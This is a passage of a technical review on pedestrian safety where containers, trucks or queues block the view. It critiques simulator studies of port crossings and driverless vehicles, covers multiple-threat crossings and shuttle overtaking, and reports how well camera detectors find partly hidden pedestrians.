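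Che and colleagues explain this by saying that fog affects pedestrians and vehicles equally and makes both more cautious. That cannot be quite right for this experiment, because the simulated vehicles drove at a constant speed in all weathers and began to brake later in fog. Any extra caution came from the pedestrians. People don't always become more cautious in poor visibility, either. Che and colleagues cite a virtual-reality study of street crossings at night by Wang, Liu, Wu and Liu (2025), in which people accepted smaller gaps.

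Large vehicles increased the accepted gap by about 12%. The "size-arrival effect" from earlier research could explain this, as people expect a large vehicle to arrive sooner than a small one at the same distance and speed. The extra caution did not produce a larger margin, and the estimated effect on PET was negative (−0.449) but not significant. Part of the reason may be that the extra time people allowed was too short to cover the extra width of the large vehicles. For a five-second gap, 12% is 0.6 seconds, but the large vehicles were 2 m wider than the small ones, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s needs 1.4 seconds to cover that distance.

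The deadline had the opposite effect on decisions, with participants waiting about 14% less and accepting gaps about 13% shorter. Che and colleagues also say in their discussion that time pressure reduced PET, but this effect was not statistically significant in their model (*p* = 0.335).

Part of the effect on gaps may also come from when the gaps occurred. The ten gaps add up to 53 seconds, and the last and longest opened about 45 seconds after the first vehicle passed. Anyone with 40 seconds to cross could not use it, unless the countdown started well after that vehicle passed. The second-to-last gap, which lasted 6.5 seconds, opened at about 38.5 seconds, almost too late to use. A participant who would normally have waited for one of these two gaps had to choose another, whether or not she felt rushed.

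Other work suggests that hurrying does change how people cross. In a 2022 simulator study by Tian and colleagues, cited by Che and colleagues, participants told to hurry chose smaller gaps and stepped out earlier. This pressure is normal in ports. GIT Security's *Health and Safety in Ports*, which reproduces guidance from the British safety regulator, describes crews working fast to catch a tide or free up a wharf, and visiting drivers who want to collect their cargo and leave.

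### Vehicles that followed a script

The researchers set in advance how close the participant had to be for a simulated vehicle to begin braking to a stop, with one distance for each combination of weather and light. The vehicles had no perception stack. By day the distance was 9 m in clear weather, 8.5 m in rain and 7 m in fog. At night it was 8 m in clear weather, 6 m in rain and 5 m in fog.

These distances came from tests of human eyesight. The researchers placed a chart of printed text along the vehicle's path in the virtual port and moved it until participants could only just read it. They used that distance as the distance at which a camera-based vehicle would detect a person. Simulator studies have long used reading distance to measure the visibility of road signs, but it is an odd substitute for pedestrian detection. Reading small print is harder than noticing a person, and the reading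 distance depends on the size of the letters and the sharpness of the headset. Reading distance is also a poor model for a truck with lidar, which works almost as well in the dark as by day.

The 5 m and 9 m thresholds are short. In another experiment, *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), where the trucks block the view, the nearest vehicles approach at 50 km/h and start braking 23 m from the pedestrian. Che and colleagues do not give the speed of their platoons, so the effect of their thresholds is hard to judge. Under the earlier tables' assumptions (a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 m/s²), a car can stop within 9 m from about 34 km/h and within 5 m from about 23 km/h. If the simulated vehicles were faster than that or had weaker brakes, some of them could not have stopped in time even when they responded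 as programmed.

The biggest problem is how the researchers modelled the containers. When a stack blocked the view, they narrowed the zone in which a vehicle could detect someone approaching from the side, setting its sideways reach to half the vehicle's width. The paper's equation appears to measure this distance from the vehicle's centreline. If so, the zone ends at the vehicle's side, and the vehicle would brake only for a person already in front of it. Without containers, it could respond while the person was still walking towards its path.

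A vehicle that brakes reaches the conflict point later, which raises *b* in the formula and so increases PET. The researchers made the vehicles respond later when containers were present, which lowered *b* in the same trials where they found a smaller PET. Some of the lost half second may therefore come from how the vehicles were set to respond, and would have appeared even if participants had crossed the same way with and without containers.

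The assumption has some basis, since a real truck also detects a worker late when she comes out from behind a stack. But it leaves out the clearance between the truck and the stack. If the truck passes with a metre to spare, a worker who has stepped past the corner is visible for that last metre, which takes her half a second to cross at 2 m/s. A fairer comparison would use the same braking rule in every trial, so that any difference in PET came from the pedestrians. A second experiment could run a real detection system on the simulated scene to measure how much later it responds when containers block its view.

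These problems weaken the result for waiting times less, because participants decide when to step out before the vehicle has any reason to brake for them. They might still learn over several trials that the vehicles respond late near containers, but the random order of the scenarios limits this learning.

### Weak points in the statistics and the sample

The four mixed models have 22 coefficients each, which makes 88 tests. If nothing in the experiment had any effect, four or five p-values would still be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. Eighteen did, so the study found more than noise, but any single result close to the threshold is suspect, including the PET result for containers (p = 0.043).

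A stricter check applies the Bonferroni correction, a simple and rather conservative way to allow for several tests, to the four container tests alone. This divides the significance threshold by four, to 0.0125. The increase in waiting time is still statistically significant (*p* = 0.005), but the decrease in PET is not.

The models also hold constant each participant's ratings of how dangerous the crossing was, but the containers themselves raised those ratings. If a person takes a longer gap because the containers make the crossing look dangerous, holding the ratings constant removes some of that effect, so the analysis may understate how cautious containers make people. The simpler one-factor analysis does not have this problem and also found no significant effect of containers on accepted gaps, so the main conclusion about gaps probably holds.

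The researchers ran eight of the 48 possible combinations of the five conditions. They chose the eight so that containers appeared equally often with each setting of the other conditions. They can therefore estimate the average effect of containers, but they cannot tell whether two conditions are worse together than separately.

In clear weather, large vehicles always came with containers and small ones never did, while in rain and fog the pairing was reversed. If containers were especially dangerous in front of large trucks, the effect would look the same as a difference between good and bad weather. Nobody in the experiment crossed in front of a large truck with a blocked view in rain or fog, an ordinary situation in a port. Che and colleagues describe time pressure, poor visibility and large vehicles as a "high-risk triad" whose parts interact dangerously. They may be right, but the experiment's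 eight scenarios cannot test whether the three interact.

No port workers took part, because the researchers could not get access to any. Of the 33 participants, 28 were postgraduates and only eight were women, so the finding that women left about a second more margin is based on very few people. Nearly three quarters had studied or worked in shipping or transport, so they knew what a port looks like but had not necessarily spent years walking around one. An experienced worker may know where trucks tend to appear, or may have crossed the same lane so often that she no longer looks carefully. We cannot tell from this experiment which effect would be stronger.

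Moving with a controller also differs from walking, because a frightened pedestrian can break into a run or jump back, and a student with a controller won't be hurt by misjudging a gap. This may be one reason crossing times hardly changed between conditions. The direction of an effect, such as longer waits when the view is blocked, is more likely to carry over to a real port than its size in seconds. A planner that assumes containers reduce a worker's margin by half a second would therefore be relying on the less transferable part of the result.

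The waiting result is still useful to developers. A pedestrian who stands beside a container stack for a long time may simply be unable to tell whether it is safe to cross, and may step out at any moment. A planner that assumes she intends to let the truck pass could therefore be wrong. Che and colleagues suggest that vehicles should treat hesitation as a sign of uncertainty, which seems sensible but can only help once the vehicle has detected her.

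### Findings and recommendations

Most of the safety measures that Che and colleagues recommend at the end of their paper go beyond what the experiment tested. They recommend that port vehicles combine cameras, radar and lidar to recognise people in hidden areas. The simulated vehicles had none of these sensors, so the results cannot show that adding them would help. A container also blocks all three, as the earlier comparison of sensors showed. They also recommend roadside cameras, mirrors and wearable tracking devices, which make more sense around stacked containers because they can reveal people behind the stack, but the experiment did not test those either.

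Their advice to build some slack into dispatch schedules, so that workers do not have to rush across vehicle lanes, has better support. Participants did accept shorter gaps under a deadline, even if the platoon's timetable exaggerated the effect. The recommendation to keep walkers and trucks apart altogether does not depend on the experiment, because the gaps people would choose do not matter if a barrier keeps them out of the lane.

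### Workers struck by vehicles in ports

The British figure given earlier, that transport accounts for over 30% of port accidents, should be treated with caution. Che and colleagues attribute it to two official sources. One appears to be *Traffic movements in ports and docks* (2019), a bulletin from the Health and Safety Executive for Northern Ireland, which contains advice for employers on separating pedestrians from vehicles but no accident figures.

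The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is the regulator for the rest of the United Kingdom. Its *A quick guide to health and safety in ports* states that most transport accidents in ports are serious or fatal. Across all industries, HSE's *Protecting workers from workplace transport* reports that moving vehicles strike and kill an average of 21 workers a year, 16% of all deaths from injuries at work. Many of these deaths involve reversing vehicles.

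American figures are more specific to ports. *Traffic Safety in Marine Terminals*, published by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, gives official counts for 2005 to 2012. In that period, 88 people died while handling marine cargo, 52 of them (59%) in transport incidents. That category includes drivers as well as pedestrians hit by vehicles, and two of the guidance's five examples are operators who died when their own machines tipped over.

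Another case resembles the experiment. A clerk left a warehouse and walked around a large container, and a forklift struck and killed him. The forklift was carrying rolls of paper that blocked the operator's view. The container and the load each blocked part of the line of sight, and clear weather would have made no difference. OSHA lists stacked materials and containers among the obstacles that increase the risk of traffic accidents in terminals. Employers have also told OSHA that incidents often happen just before the end of a shift, which may reflect hurry, tiredness or both.

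OSHA's *Longshoring and Marine Terminals* summarises 42 deaths from the agency's case files. The most frequent cause was a vehicle striking or running over a worker. Three of the 17 cases it classes as vehicular accidents involve a forklift or similar machine with an obstructed forward view. One was turning around a large container handler, one approaching a container and one entering a shed. The cases were selected for training, so three in 17 is not an estimate of how often a blocked view contributes to deaths.

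The Port Health and Safety Leadership Group's *Port Sector Insights Picture and Action Plan*, produced jointly by regulators, port companies and unions, counts 18 deaths and 397 serious injuries over ten years in New Zealand's smaller port industry. The most common causes of death were falls from height and crushing by vehicles, machinery or cargo. Forklifts and trucks were linked to more of the serious injuries than any other equipment.

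The most direct count of vehicles hitting pedestrians comes from an industry body, the International Cargo Handling Association, which analysed nearly 500 incidents involving shore workers over 25 years. These collisions made up 23% of the high-consequence incidents, close behind crushing by cargo (Crisp, 2025, *ICHCA tracks 25 years of hazards*). Most of these collisions involved mobile handling equipment, the machines that lift and carry cargo around a terminal.

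These totals do not show how often an obstacle hid the worker from the vehicle. They also come mainly from ports where people drive the machines, but some ports are introducing driverless vehicles. *DP World Antwerp trials autonomous container transportation* (Awan, 2026) describes a driverless vehicle carrying empty containers through mixed traffic at a busy Belgian terminal. *Autonomous News* (Maritime Logistics Professional, 2026) reports that a port operator in Hong Kong has launched a fleet of trucks without cabs that work alongside conventional vehicles. If operators of such fleets recorded what stood between the truck and the worker in every near miss, researchers could compare real margins beside containers with the half second that Che and colleagues found in simulation.

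## What changes when a truck or a queue of cars blocks the view?

Unlike a container beside the traffic, a truck can hide a pedestrian because it has stopped to let her cross. She may take this as a sign that the road is clear, while a driver in the next lane cannot see why the truck stopped and drives past.

Road-safety engineers call this a multiple-threat crossing. The National Academies' *Human Factors Guidelines for Road Systems* (2025) describe it step by step for a road with two lanes in each direction. The first vehicle, in the lane nearest the pavement, brakes for a pedestrian and blocks the line of sight between her and a second vehicle approaching in the other lane. The second driver has to notice the first vehicle braking and assume someone is crossing in front of it. The pedestrian has to expect a second vehicle and check that it is slowing before she enters its lane. The guidelines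 describe this sequence as a best case, and real drivers and pedestrians often skip a step.

Nobody knows exactly how many crashes happen this way. The American *Pedestrian Safety Guide and Countermeasure Selection System* has a crash category for them, but police may file many under other headings. PBIC (2018), an American information centre on walking and cycling, pointed out in a webinar that crash reports may omit a vehicle that blocked the driver's view. A crash recorded as a pedestrian dashing out on a multi-lane road could therefore have been a multiple-threat crash. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Safety Effects of Marked Versus Unmarked Crosswalks at Uncontrolled Locations* (2005) found higher pedestrian crash rates on roads with three or more lanes than on two-lane roads. Multiple-threat crashes may contribute to this difference, but wider roads also take longer to cross.

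### Where the first vehicle stops

The view past a stopped truck depends heavily on how far short of the crossing it stops. Suppose its front is *g* metres from the line the pedestrian is walking along. She has *p* metres to go before she draws level with the side of the truck nearest the second lane, and the second driver's eyes (or sensor) will pass *q* metres beyond that side. The two can first see each other when the second vehicle is

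*g*(1 + *q*/*p*)

metres from her line. This is the earlier formula for a container corner, rearranged.

With *p* = 1 m and *q* = 2 m, each metre of space in front of the truck gives the second driver three metres of view. If the truck stops 1 m short, the driver has 3 m in which to react. If it stops 6 m short, the driver has 18 m, about what a car needs to stop from 50 km/h on a dry road. The pedestrian can also improve the view by pausing nearer the truck's edge. If they pause half a metre from it, each metre in front of the truck gives five metres of view.

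Road authorities can paint a yield line well before the crosswalk, with a sign telling drivers to wait there. The National Academies recommend such lines for multiple-threat crossings because they help the second driver see the pedestrian.

### An experiment with driverless trucks

In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads*, Ye, Che and colleagues had 54 people aged 20 to 29, recruited on a university campus, cross a virtual two-lane, one-way road without traffic lights. Two driverless vehicles approached in the near lane at 50 km/h, one 5 m behind the other. They began to brake 23 m from the participant and stopped before reaching the participant's path. A driverless car approached in the far lane, also at 50 km/h.

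The near-side vehicles were either trucks 4.1 m tall or cars 1.5 m tall, the weather was sunny or rainy, and the far-side car either yielded or kept going. Words on the far-side car's roof and side showed which it would do. Each participant crossed 11 times in random order, once in each of the eight combinations and three times with a warning.

The yielding car was not very safe either. It started braking when it came within 10 m of the participant, but by the paper's figures it needed 11.2 m to stop from 50 km/h in the dry and 12.4 m in the rain. If it was still at full speed when it started braking, it would have reached the participant at about 16 km/h in the dry or 22 km/h in the rain (this report's calculation).

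Ye and colleagues measured safety in the far lane by the pedestrian's time advantage over the car, which is the car's time to reach the point where their paths cross minus hers. Each time is the distance to that point divided by current speed. If the car is two seconds away and she is 1.2 seconds away, her advantage is 0.8 seconds. Her score for the crossing is her smallest advantage while both are less than 2.5 seconds away.

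Trucks in the near lane reduced this score by an average of 1.494 seconds (95% interval: 1.159 to 1.829). Participants had about 1.9 seconds to spare when the near-side vehicles were cars and only 0.4 seconds when they were trucks. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers less than 6 m in 0.4 seconds.

The size of the drop is convincing, but the scores are a little odd. If both arrival times are under 2.5 seconds, they cannot differ by more than that, yet the highest reported score is 8.81 seconds. The lowest is 0.01, although someone who let the car go first should have scored below zero. The paper does not explain either figure.

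### Why caution in the near lane did not help in the far one

On a ten-point scale, participants rated the danger in the near lane about three points higher with trucks than with cars, and rain added another point. Ye and colleagues conclude that fear of the trucks led people to leave a bigger safety margin in front of them in dry weather, but that longer braking distances cancelled this benefit in rain.

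The evidence for that bigger margin is weak. It comes from a measure called deceleration to safety time, which compares the braking a vehicle would have needed with the braking it actually did. The score is negative when the pedestrian clears the lane before the vehicle would have arrived without braking. The paper treats a more negative score as safer, but its formula gives more negative scores to narrower escapes. A pedestrian who clears the lane five seconds ahead of a truck on a dry road scores about −0.5, while one who clears it a fifth of a second ahead scores about −13.

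A few near misses can therefore look like caution. For trucks in rain with a non-yielding far-side car, 53 scores just above zero and one score of −13.73, the lowest in the study, would produce almost exactly the reported average and spread.

A better sign of caution is that participants reached the far lane about a second later when the near-side vehicles were trucks. But waiting for a truck to stop only removes the danger from the truck. The pedestrian learns nothing about the far lane, where the car keeps coming while she waits. Participants rated the far lane about one point more dangerous with trucks, so they had not forgotten about it, but they could not see the car well enough to time their next step.

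### How much of the effect was occlusion?

Ye and colleagues divided the 1.494 seconds into two parts using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Here, that step was the time at which the pedestrian reached the far lane. Trucks delayed this arrival by 1.004 seconds, and each second of delay was associated with a loss of 0.403 seconds of advantage. The delay therefore accounts for 0.405 seconds (1.004 × 0.403), or 27.1% of the total. Ye and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.089 seconds (72.9%) to occlusion.

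That second figure is what the delay does not explain, so it includes every other difference between the trucks and the cars, such as braking. The table shows where each vehicle would have stopped if it braked from 23 m at the rate the paper lists. The last column applies the formula above with *p* = 1 m and *q* = 2 m. All the figures are original calculations.

| Near-side vehicle | Time to stop | Distance left to the crossing | Far-side car visible from |
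|---|---|---|---|
| Car, dry | 1.6 s | 11.8 m | 35 m |
| Car, rain | 1.8 s | 10.6 m | 32 m |
| Truck, dry | 2.6 s | 5.0 m | 15 m |
| Truck, rain | 3.2 s | 1.0 m | 3 m |

The trucks took 1.0 to 1.4 seconds longer to stop than the cars, which is close to the one-second delay in reaching the far lane. Participants may simply have waited for whatever was coming to stop, without being any more careful in front of a truck. The trucks also stopped much nearer the crossing, so a car with a truck's brakes would have blocked more of the view than the cars in the experiment did. (Most adults can see over a car 1.5 m tall in any case.)

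The trucks were also 4 m wide, twice the width of the cars and far wider than an ordinary road truck. If both drove in the middle of the lane, the truck's side was a metre closer to the far-side car's path. A pedestrian walking past the truck at 2 m/s would have had half a second less between coming into view and reaching that path, as with less clearance beside a parked van.

Some details do support occlusion. When the near-side vehicles were cars, participants had about 0.8 seconds more advantage if the far-side car yielded than if it kept going. With trucks in the way, its yielding brought no gain at all. The trucks were equally wide and equally slow to stop in both cases, so a likely explanation is that they hid the far-side car's message and its braking. Where the trucks stopped seems to have mattered less than the table suggests. They stopped 4 m nearer the crossing in rain than in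 the dry, but the average advantage fell only from about 0.5 to 0.4 seconds. (It may have had little room left to fall.)

The 27.1% may also include some of the effect of occlusion. A pedestrian who stops at the truck's edge to look round it reaches the far lane later because she cannot see, and the analysis counts that as delay. Occlusion probably explains much of the lost time, but this experiment cannot show what percentage. Researchers could measure it by making the trucks transparent in some trials while keeping their width, brakes and stopping point the same.

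### Three warnings

The three extra crossings used trucks, rain and, according to the paper, a far-side car that did not yield. In one, the near-side truck displayed "Caution blind spot". In another, the far-side car projected the same words onto the road in front of it. In the third, participants heard a three-second alarm through the headset. The table gives the estimated effects compared with no warning. A dash means the paper reports no significant effect.

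| Measure | Message on the truck | Message on the road | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated danger, near lane (points) | +0.33 | +0.89 | +0.72 |
| Rated danger, far lane (points) | +0.30 | +0.87 | +0.46 |
| Time advantage over far-side car | – | +0.26 s | – |
| Waiting before the near lane | +1.20 s | – | – |
| Time to cross the near lane | −0.39 s | – | – |
| Time to cross the far lane | – | +0.22 s | – |
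| Time looking at the near-side vehicle | +0.61 s | −0.95 s | – |

All three warnings made people feel less safe, but only the projected message improved the time advantage. It also lowered the near-lane braking score by 0.142, which is hard to interpret for the reason given above. Ye and colleagues argue that pedestrians need to know where the danger is as well as that it exists. The message on the truck made people look longer at a vehicle that had already stopped, and the sound came from no particular direction. The projected message appeared in the far lane, ahead of the hidden car, so a pedestrian might see the words before the car. This explanation is sensible, and comparing the two written messages is a good test of it because their wording was identical.

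The no-warning results seem to come from the wrong trials. In the paper's appendix, the no-warning averages for danger ratings, braking score and time advantage match those for trucks in rain with a *yielding* far-side car, where the time advantage is 0.18 seconds. The time advantage is 0.57 seconds in the matching trials with a non-yielding car and 0.44 seconds with the projected message, so the projection did not help on that comparison.

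The increase in far-lane danger ratings also disappears, because participants already gave an average rating of 8.54 when the car didn't yield and there was no warning, compared with 8.57 with the projection and less with the other two warnings. The near-lane ratings still rise. The far-side car may have yielded in the warning trials, in which case the paper's comparison would be fair but its description of the trials would be wrong. Checking the raw data could settle this. Until then, this experiment doesn't justify choosing a projector over a loudspeaker.

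### What a warning asks of the pedestrian

Even if the 0.26-second figure is right, it recovers only about a sixth of the time lost to the trucks. To benefit, a pedestrian has to notice the words, read them and work out that "Caution blind spot" means a car is about to cross in front of her. Young children, blind people and people who don't read the language cannot do that. Daylight and wet tarmac can also make a message projected on a real road harder to see.

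The far-side car is in a better position to prevent the collision. To know when to project a warning, it must be able to tell that stopped trucks are hiding a crossing, and if it can tell that, it can slow down. In this scenario it drives on and leaves the pedestrian to get out of its way. At 50 km/h, a car passing 1 m from a stopped truck is travelling at five times the strict limit calculated earlier for a blind edge with that clearance. A projected message could be useful in addition to slowing down, but it is a poor substitute.

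Pedestrians might also come to rely on the warnings. Someone used to seeing them projected on the road could assume that no car is coming when there is no projection, but an old car without a projector may be approaching. Each participant saw the projection only once, so the experiment could not show whether people would develop this habit.

### Queues in the opposite lane

Oncoming traffic can also hide a pedestrian. In *Interactions between autonomous vehicles and pedestrians at unsignalized mid-block crosswalks*, Zhu, Iryo-Asano and colleagues (2021) simulated an autonomous vehicle approaching a crosswalk between junctions while pedestrians set out from the far pavement. The pedestrians have to cross the opposite lane first, and vehicles in that lane can block the line of sight.

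A line of cars stopped just past a crosswalk can hide a pedestrian walking behind the last car from an autonomous vehicle approaching from the front of the queue. Zhu and colleagues found that, with a stationary queue, the share of close calls depended only on the distance between the last car and the crosswalk, and rose sharply when that distance fell below 15 m. They counted a close call when the post-encroachment time, the margin also used in the port study, was short.

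The 15 m threshold is specific to the simulated road and should not be generalized, but the result is consistent with the sight-line formula.

When the opposing traffic was moving freely, the results also depended on the size and number of the vehicles and on when pedestrians decided to cross. Close calls were most common at 300 to 400 pedestrians an hour. Zhu and colleagues also gave some simulated vehicles a memory of pedestrians they had detected earlier. This largely removed the effect of the opposing vehicles when traffic was flowing, but not when it was queuing. Moving cars leave gaps through which the vehicle can detect a pedestrian, whereas a standing queue can hide the pedestrian during the whole approach.

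### Drivers who overtake a careful shuttle

A driverless vehicle can also create a multiple-threat crossing by behaving correctly. *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle* (Morris, Craig and colleagues, 2024) reports 2022 observations of the Med City Mover, a driverless shuttle in Rochester, Minnesota. The shuttle carried an operator and had a top speed of about 11 mph (18 km/h). The researchers watched pedestrians and also stepped up to crosswalks themselves to see what drivers would do.

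When the shuttle turned right at traffic lights, it yielded to pedestrians about 95% of the time, compared with 84% for ordinary vehicles on the same route. The danger came from drivers behind it. At crosswalks without lights, drivers sometimes passed a vehicle that had stopped for a pedestrian. This happened 10 times in 55 crossings involving the shuttle, compared with five times in 924 crossings with only ordinary vehicles.

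That is about 34 times as often per crossing. The report gives 36 because it rounded one of the rates before dividing. The ratio exaggerates the difference in how drivers behaved, because drivers can overtake a yielding vehicle only if one has yielded, and ordinary drivers often didn't yield. But even if ordinary drivers had yielded in only a quarter of the 924 crossings, the shuttle's rate would still be about eight times theirs. The ratio also depends on the location. It falls to about five if the comparison is with a busier crosswalk away from the shuttle's route, where drivers made 20 such passes in 556 crossings. Ten passes are too few for a precise figure, but the danger is clearly real.

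To find the cause, Morris and colleagues showed 85 people at the Minnesota State Fair videos taken from behind the shuttle or a white van. The vehicle drove at 10 or 25 mph (16 or 40 km/h) and then stopped at a crosswalk. At the lower speed, 62% chose to pass the shuttle and 56% the van. At the higher speed, the figures were 49% and 44%. The vehicle's appearance made no clear difference, so people seem to have been impatient with slow vehicles in general.

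The researchers recommend that such shuttles drive closer to the speed of surrounding traffic. That might reduce overtaking, but it makes the shuttle more dangerous near a blind spot. Assuming the same braking and delay as for the earlier car on a dry road, going from 11 to 25 mph lengthens the stopping distance from about 3 m to about 12 m. The report's other suggestion, to keep slow shuttles off busy roads, avoids this problem.

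The shuttle's lights also misled people. It flashed its hazard lights when it stopped for a pedestrian, but in an online survey, 56% of those shown these lights thought it was loading or unloading passengers, and only 21% thought it was yielding to someone. A driver who thinks a shuttle is letting passengers off has little reason to wait behind it and won't infer that someone may be crossing in front of it, as drivers must at a multiple-threat crossing.

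In a driving simulator, Morris and colleagues tested replacing the shuttle's hazard lights with a screen on its back that showed a pedestrian symbol and text. Forty-six drivers each came up behind the shuttle four times as it stopped for a pedestrian. The published counts add up to drivers passing the shuttle in 16 of 60 encounters with the hazard lights and 6 of 64 with the screen. The report's statistical model gives a similar reduction of about 60%, although its summary gives the figure as "almost 40%".

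The screen informs the driver who is about to overtake, so the pedestrian does not have to do anything. It would also suit a driverless truck, though Ye and colleagues did not test a similar screen. The shuttle's operators also moved its stopping point back 4 feet (1.2 m) because pedestrians had said they were uncomfortable when it stopped right at the white line. With the distances used above, this lets an overtaking driver see the pedestrian from almost 4 m further away.

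## How well can a vehicle detect a partly or fully hidden pedestrian?

A longer view of a crossing helps only if the vehicle's software recognises the pedestrian there. When someone steps out from behind a van, only a shoulder or one leg may be visible at first. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) ran a widely used camera detector called YOLOv8 on KITTI, a collection of German street scenes. The detector missed 3% of the fully visible pedestrians and 27% of the largely occluded ones. The occluded pedestrians were about 17 m away on average, slightly less than the distance a car needs to stop from 50 km/h.

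*Detecting Darting Out Pedestrians With Occlusion Aware Sensor Fusion* (Palffy, Kooij and Gavrila, 2023) cites a German analysis in which 26% of accidents with crossing pedestrians involved some visual occlusion.

### Why a half-hidden person is hard to detect

A camera detector looks for patterns it has learned from labelled images. It draws a box around each likely person and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software then drops every box that scores below a set threshold.

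Occlusion first reduces the amount of data the sensors collect. A person half hidden behind a car covers about half as many pixels and returns about half as many lidar points. The number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance, so if a lidar needs 40 points to determine a person's outline, a half-hidden person has to be about 30% closer than a fully visible one (an original calculation).

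Detection also depends on which part of the body is hidden. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on almost 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Hiding a joint of the lower body, the part that parked cars hide, raised the miss rate by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 12 points for the arms and shoulders and 5 for the head. These figures overstate the importance of any single joint, because someone with a hidden ankle usually has a hidden knee as well, and the comparison does not separate the two. The detectors also missed people seen from the side more often than people facing towards or away from the camera, and a person crossing the road is usually side-on.

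The box a detector draws around a pedestrian behind a car includes part of the car, so the detector bases its score on both. Detectors usually propose several overlapping boxes for each person, and a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the others. *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this step fails when only a head is visible. The detector may give a box a high score for containing a person even though the box is badly placed, and non-maximum suppression can then delete a better box, including one around a neighbouring pedestrian.

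A detected box must also pass a confidence threshold. The detector may place a box correctly around a partly hidden person but give it a score of 0.4. If the threshold is 0.5, the vehicle will treat the space as empty.

### What confirmation costs at 30 km/h

A single detection may be a mistake, so many systems wait for several in a row before they act. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and the software needs three consecutive detections. If the detector never misses, the third detection comes 0.2 seconds after the first image of the pedestrian. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers 1.7 m in that time.

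Any missed detection restarts the count. At the KITTI miss rates, the car needs an average of 3.2 images to confirm a fully visible person and 5.8 to confirm a largely occluded one. It travels 1.8 m in the first case and 4.0 m in the second. If a car that brakes at 7 m/s² would have stopped just short of the pedestrian, braking 2.2 m later makes it hit her at about 20 km/h.

These calculations are original to this report and assume that a miss in one image doesn't change the chance of a miss in the next. In practice, misses cluster because the same bumper hides the same legs for several images in a row. A vehicle would therefore confirm some hidden pedestrians as quickly as visible ones, but take much longer than the average to confirm others.

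### Miss rates and benchmarks

The miss rate is the share of pedestrians that a detector fails to find. It depends on the detector's confidence threshold, so researchers usually report a log-average miss rate, which is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine thresholds. These thresholds are set to produce between one false detection per hundred images and one per image. Some of them are stricter than a car would use, so a score of 37% does not mean that a car would miss 37% of people on the street.

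CityPersons, a set of 5,000 street images taken mainly in Germany, is the usual test of how well detectors handle occlusion. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) gives the standard occlusion bands. Pedestrians in the "reasonable" band are less than 35% hidden, and those in the "heavy" band are 35% to 80% hidden. Both bands exclude pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), the reasonable band goes up to 40%.

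In the table, the KITTI row gives the share of pedestrians missed. The other rows give log-average miss rates, so they can be compared with each other but not with the KITTI row.

| Test and system | Visible or lightly occluded | Heavily occluded |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI, YOLOv8 (2026) | 3% | 27% |
| CityPersons, PedesFormer (January 2026) | not listed | 36.9% |
| CityPersons, F2DNet (2022) | 8.7% | 32.6% |
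| CityPersons, CSP (2019) | 11.0% | 49.3% |
| EuroCity Persons, top daytime entry (2020) | 4.2% | 21.6% |

The 2026 CityPersons score comes from Wizwand's leaderboard *Pedestrian Detection on CityPersons highly occluded (HO)*, where other entries from the same month range from 37.4% to 49.3%. The older CityPersons scores come from Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, and the EuroCity scores come from EuroCity Persons' *Detection benchmark*, which no longer accepts entries. CSP scores 49.3% in both CityPersons lists, which suggests that they use the same protocol. If so, the best listed result of January 2026 is worse than F2DNet's from 2022. The leaderboard omits F2DNet and may omit better recent systems, but nothing on it suggests that detecting heavily occluded pedestrians is close to solved.

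Benchmark scores also combine people a car is about to hit with people it will not reach for some time. Feifel and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 km/h on a slippery road needs 22 m to stop, and that an adult at that distance is about 190 pixels tall. A 50-pixel adult is therefore more than 80 m away. They sorted the clearly visible pedestrians in the CityPersons validation images by height and found 348 in the foreground and 1,269 in the background. At its most sensitive setting, each of the 44 detectors they trained missed at most one of the 348 foreground pedestrians (0.29%).

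That is reassuring about visible people nearby, but the foreground group excludes anyone substantially occluded. It therefore doesn't include the pedestrians this reference is mainly about, who are both close and half hidden. The KITTI result is closer to that case, and the detector missed more than a quarter of the pedestrians there.

### Recovering the missing part

One way to detect partly hidden pedestrians better is to train the detector to recognize the visible part of a body as well as the whole. In *Mutual-Supervised Feature Modulation Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2020), a second branch of the network learns from boxes drawn around the visible part only. Adding this branch and using it to guide the full-body branch cut the log-average miss rate for heavy occlusion from 47.9% to 38.5%. The miss rate for the reasonable band fell less, from 11.9% to 10.1%.

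Other systems estimate the hidden part of the body. *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) describes models that use shapes learned from other examples to predict an object's full outline, including the hidden part. This improved the outlines of occluded objects by about five percentage points. Ordinary detectors already do something similar, because KITTI's labels give each pedestrian a full-height box even when a car covers the legs. Onyenweaku and colleagues calculated people's heights from the predicted boxes and found a median of 1.83 m for visible pedestrians and 1.81 m for largely occluded ones. The detector therefore estimates the position of hidden legs well once it has found the person. Finding the person is harder, and a more accurate outline does not help when the system misses someone.

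Developers can also hide random patches of people in the training images so that the detector learns to recognize people without them. Onyenweaku and colleagues found that this raised average precision, a combined score for misses and false detections, by 0.041 on hard KITTI scenes but did not help on CityPersons. Local conditions made a much bigger difference. A detector trained on KITTI scored 0.88 on KITTI and 0.45 on 350 street images from Lagos, while one trained on CityPersons scored 0.74 on those Lagos images. A gain of a few hundredths on a German benchmark could easily disappear in a container port, where the clothing, vehicles and camera angles are different.

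*DensePed-Lite* lowers a detection's confidence score when the position of the bounding box's edges is uncertain. Together with two other changes, this raised the share of CityPersons pedestrians found from 51.3% to 52.9%, and the share of detections that were correct from 76.0% to 79.7%. The detector is small and designed for cheap hardware, which partly explains why it still missed nearly half of all pedestrians. The paper does not separate the results by occlusion, so the gain for hidden pedestrians is unknown.

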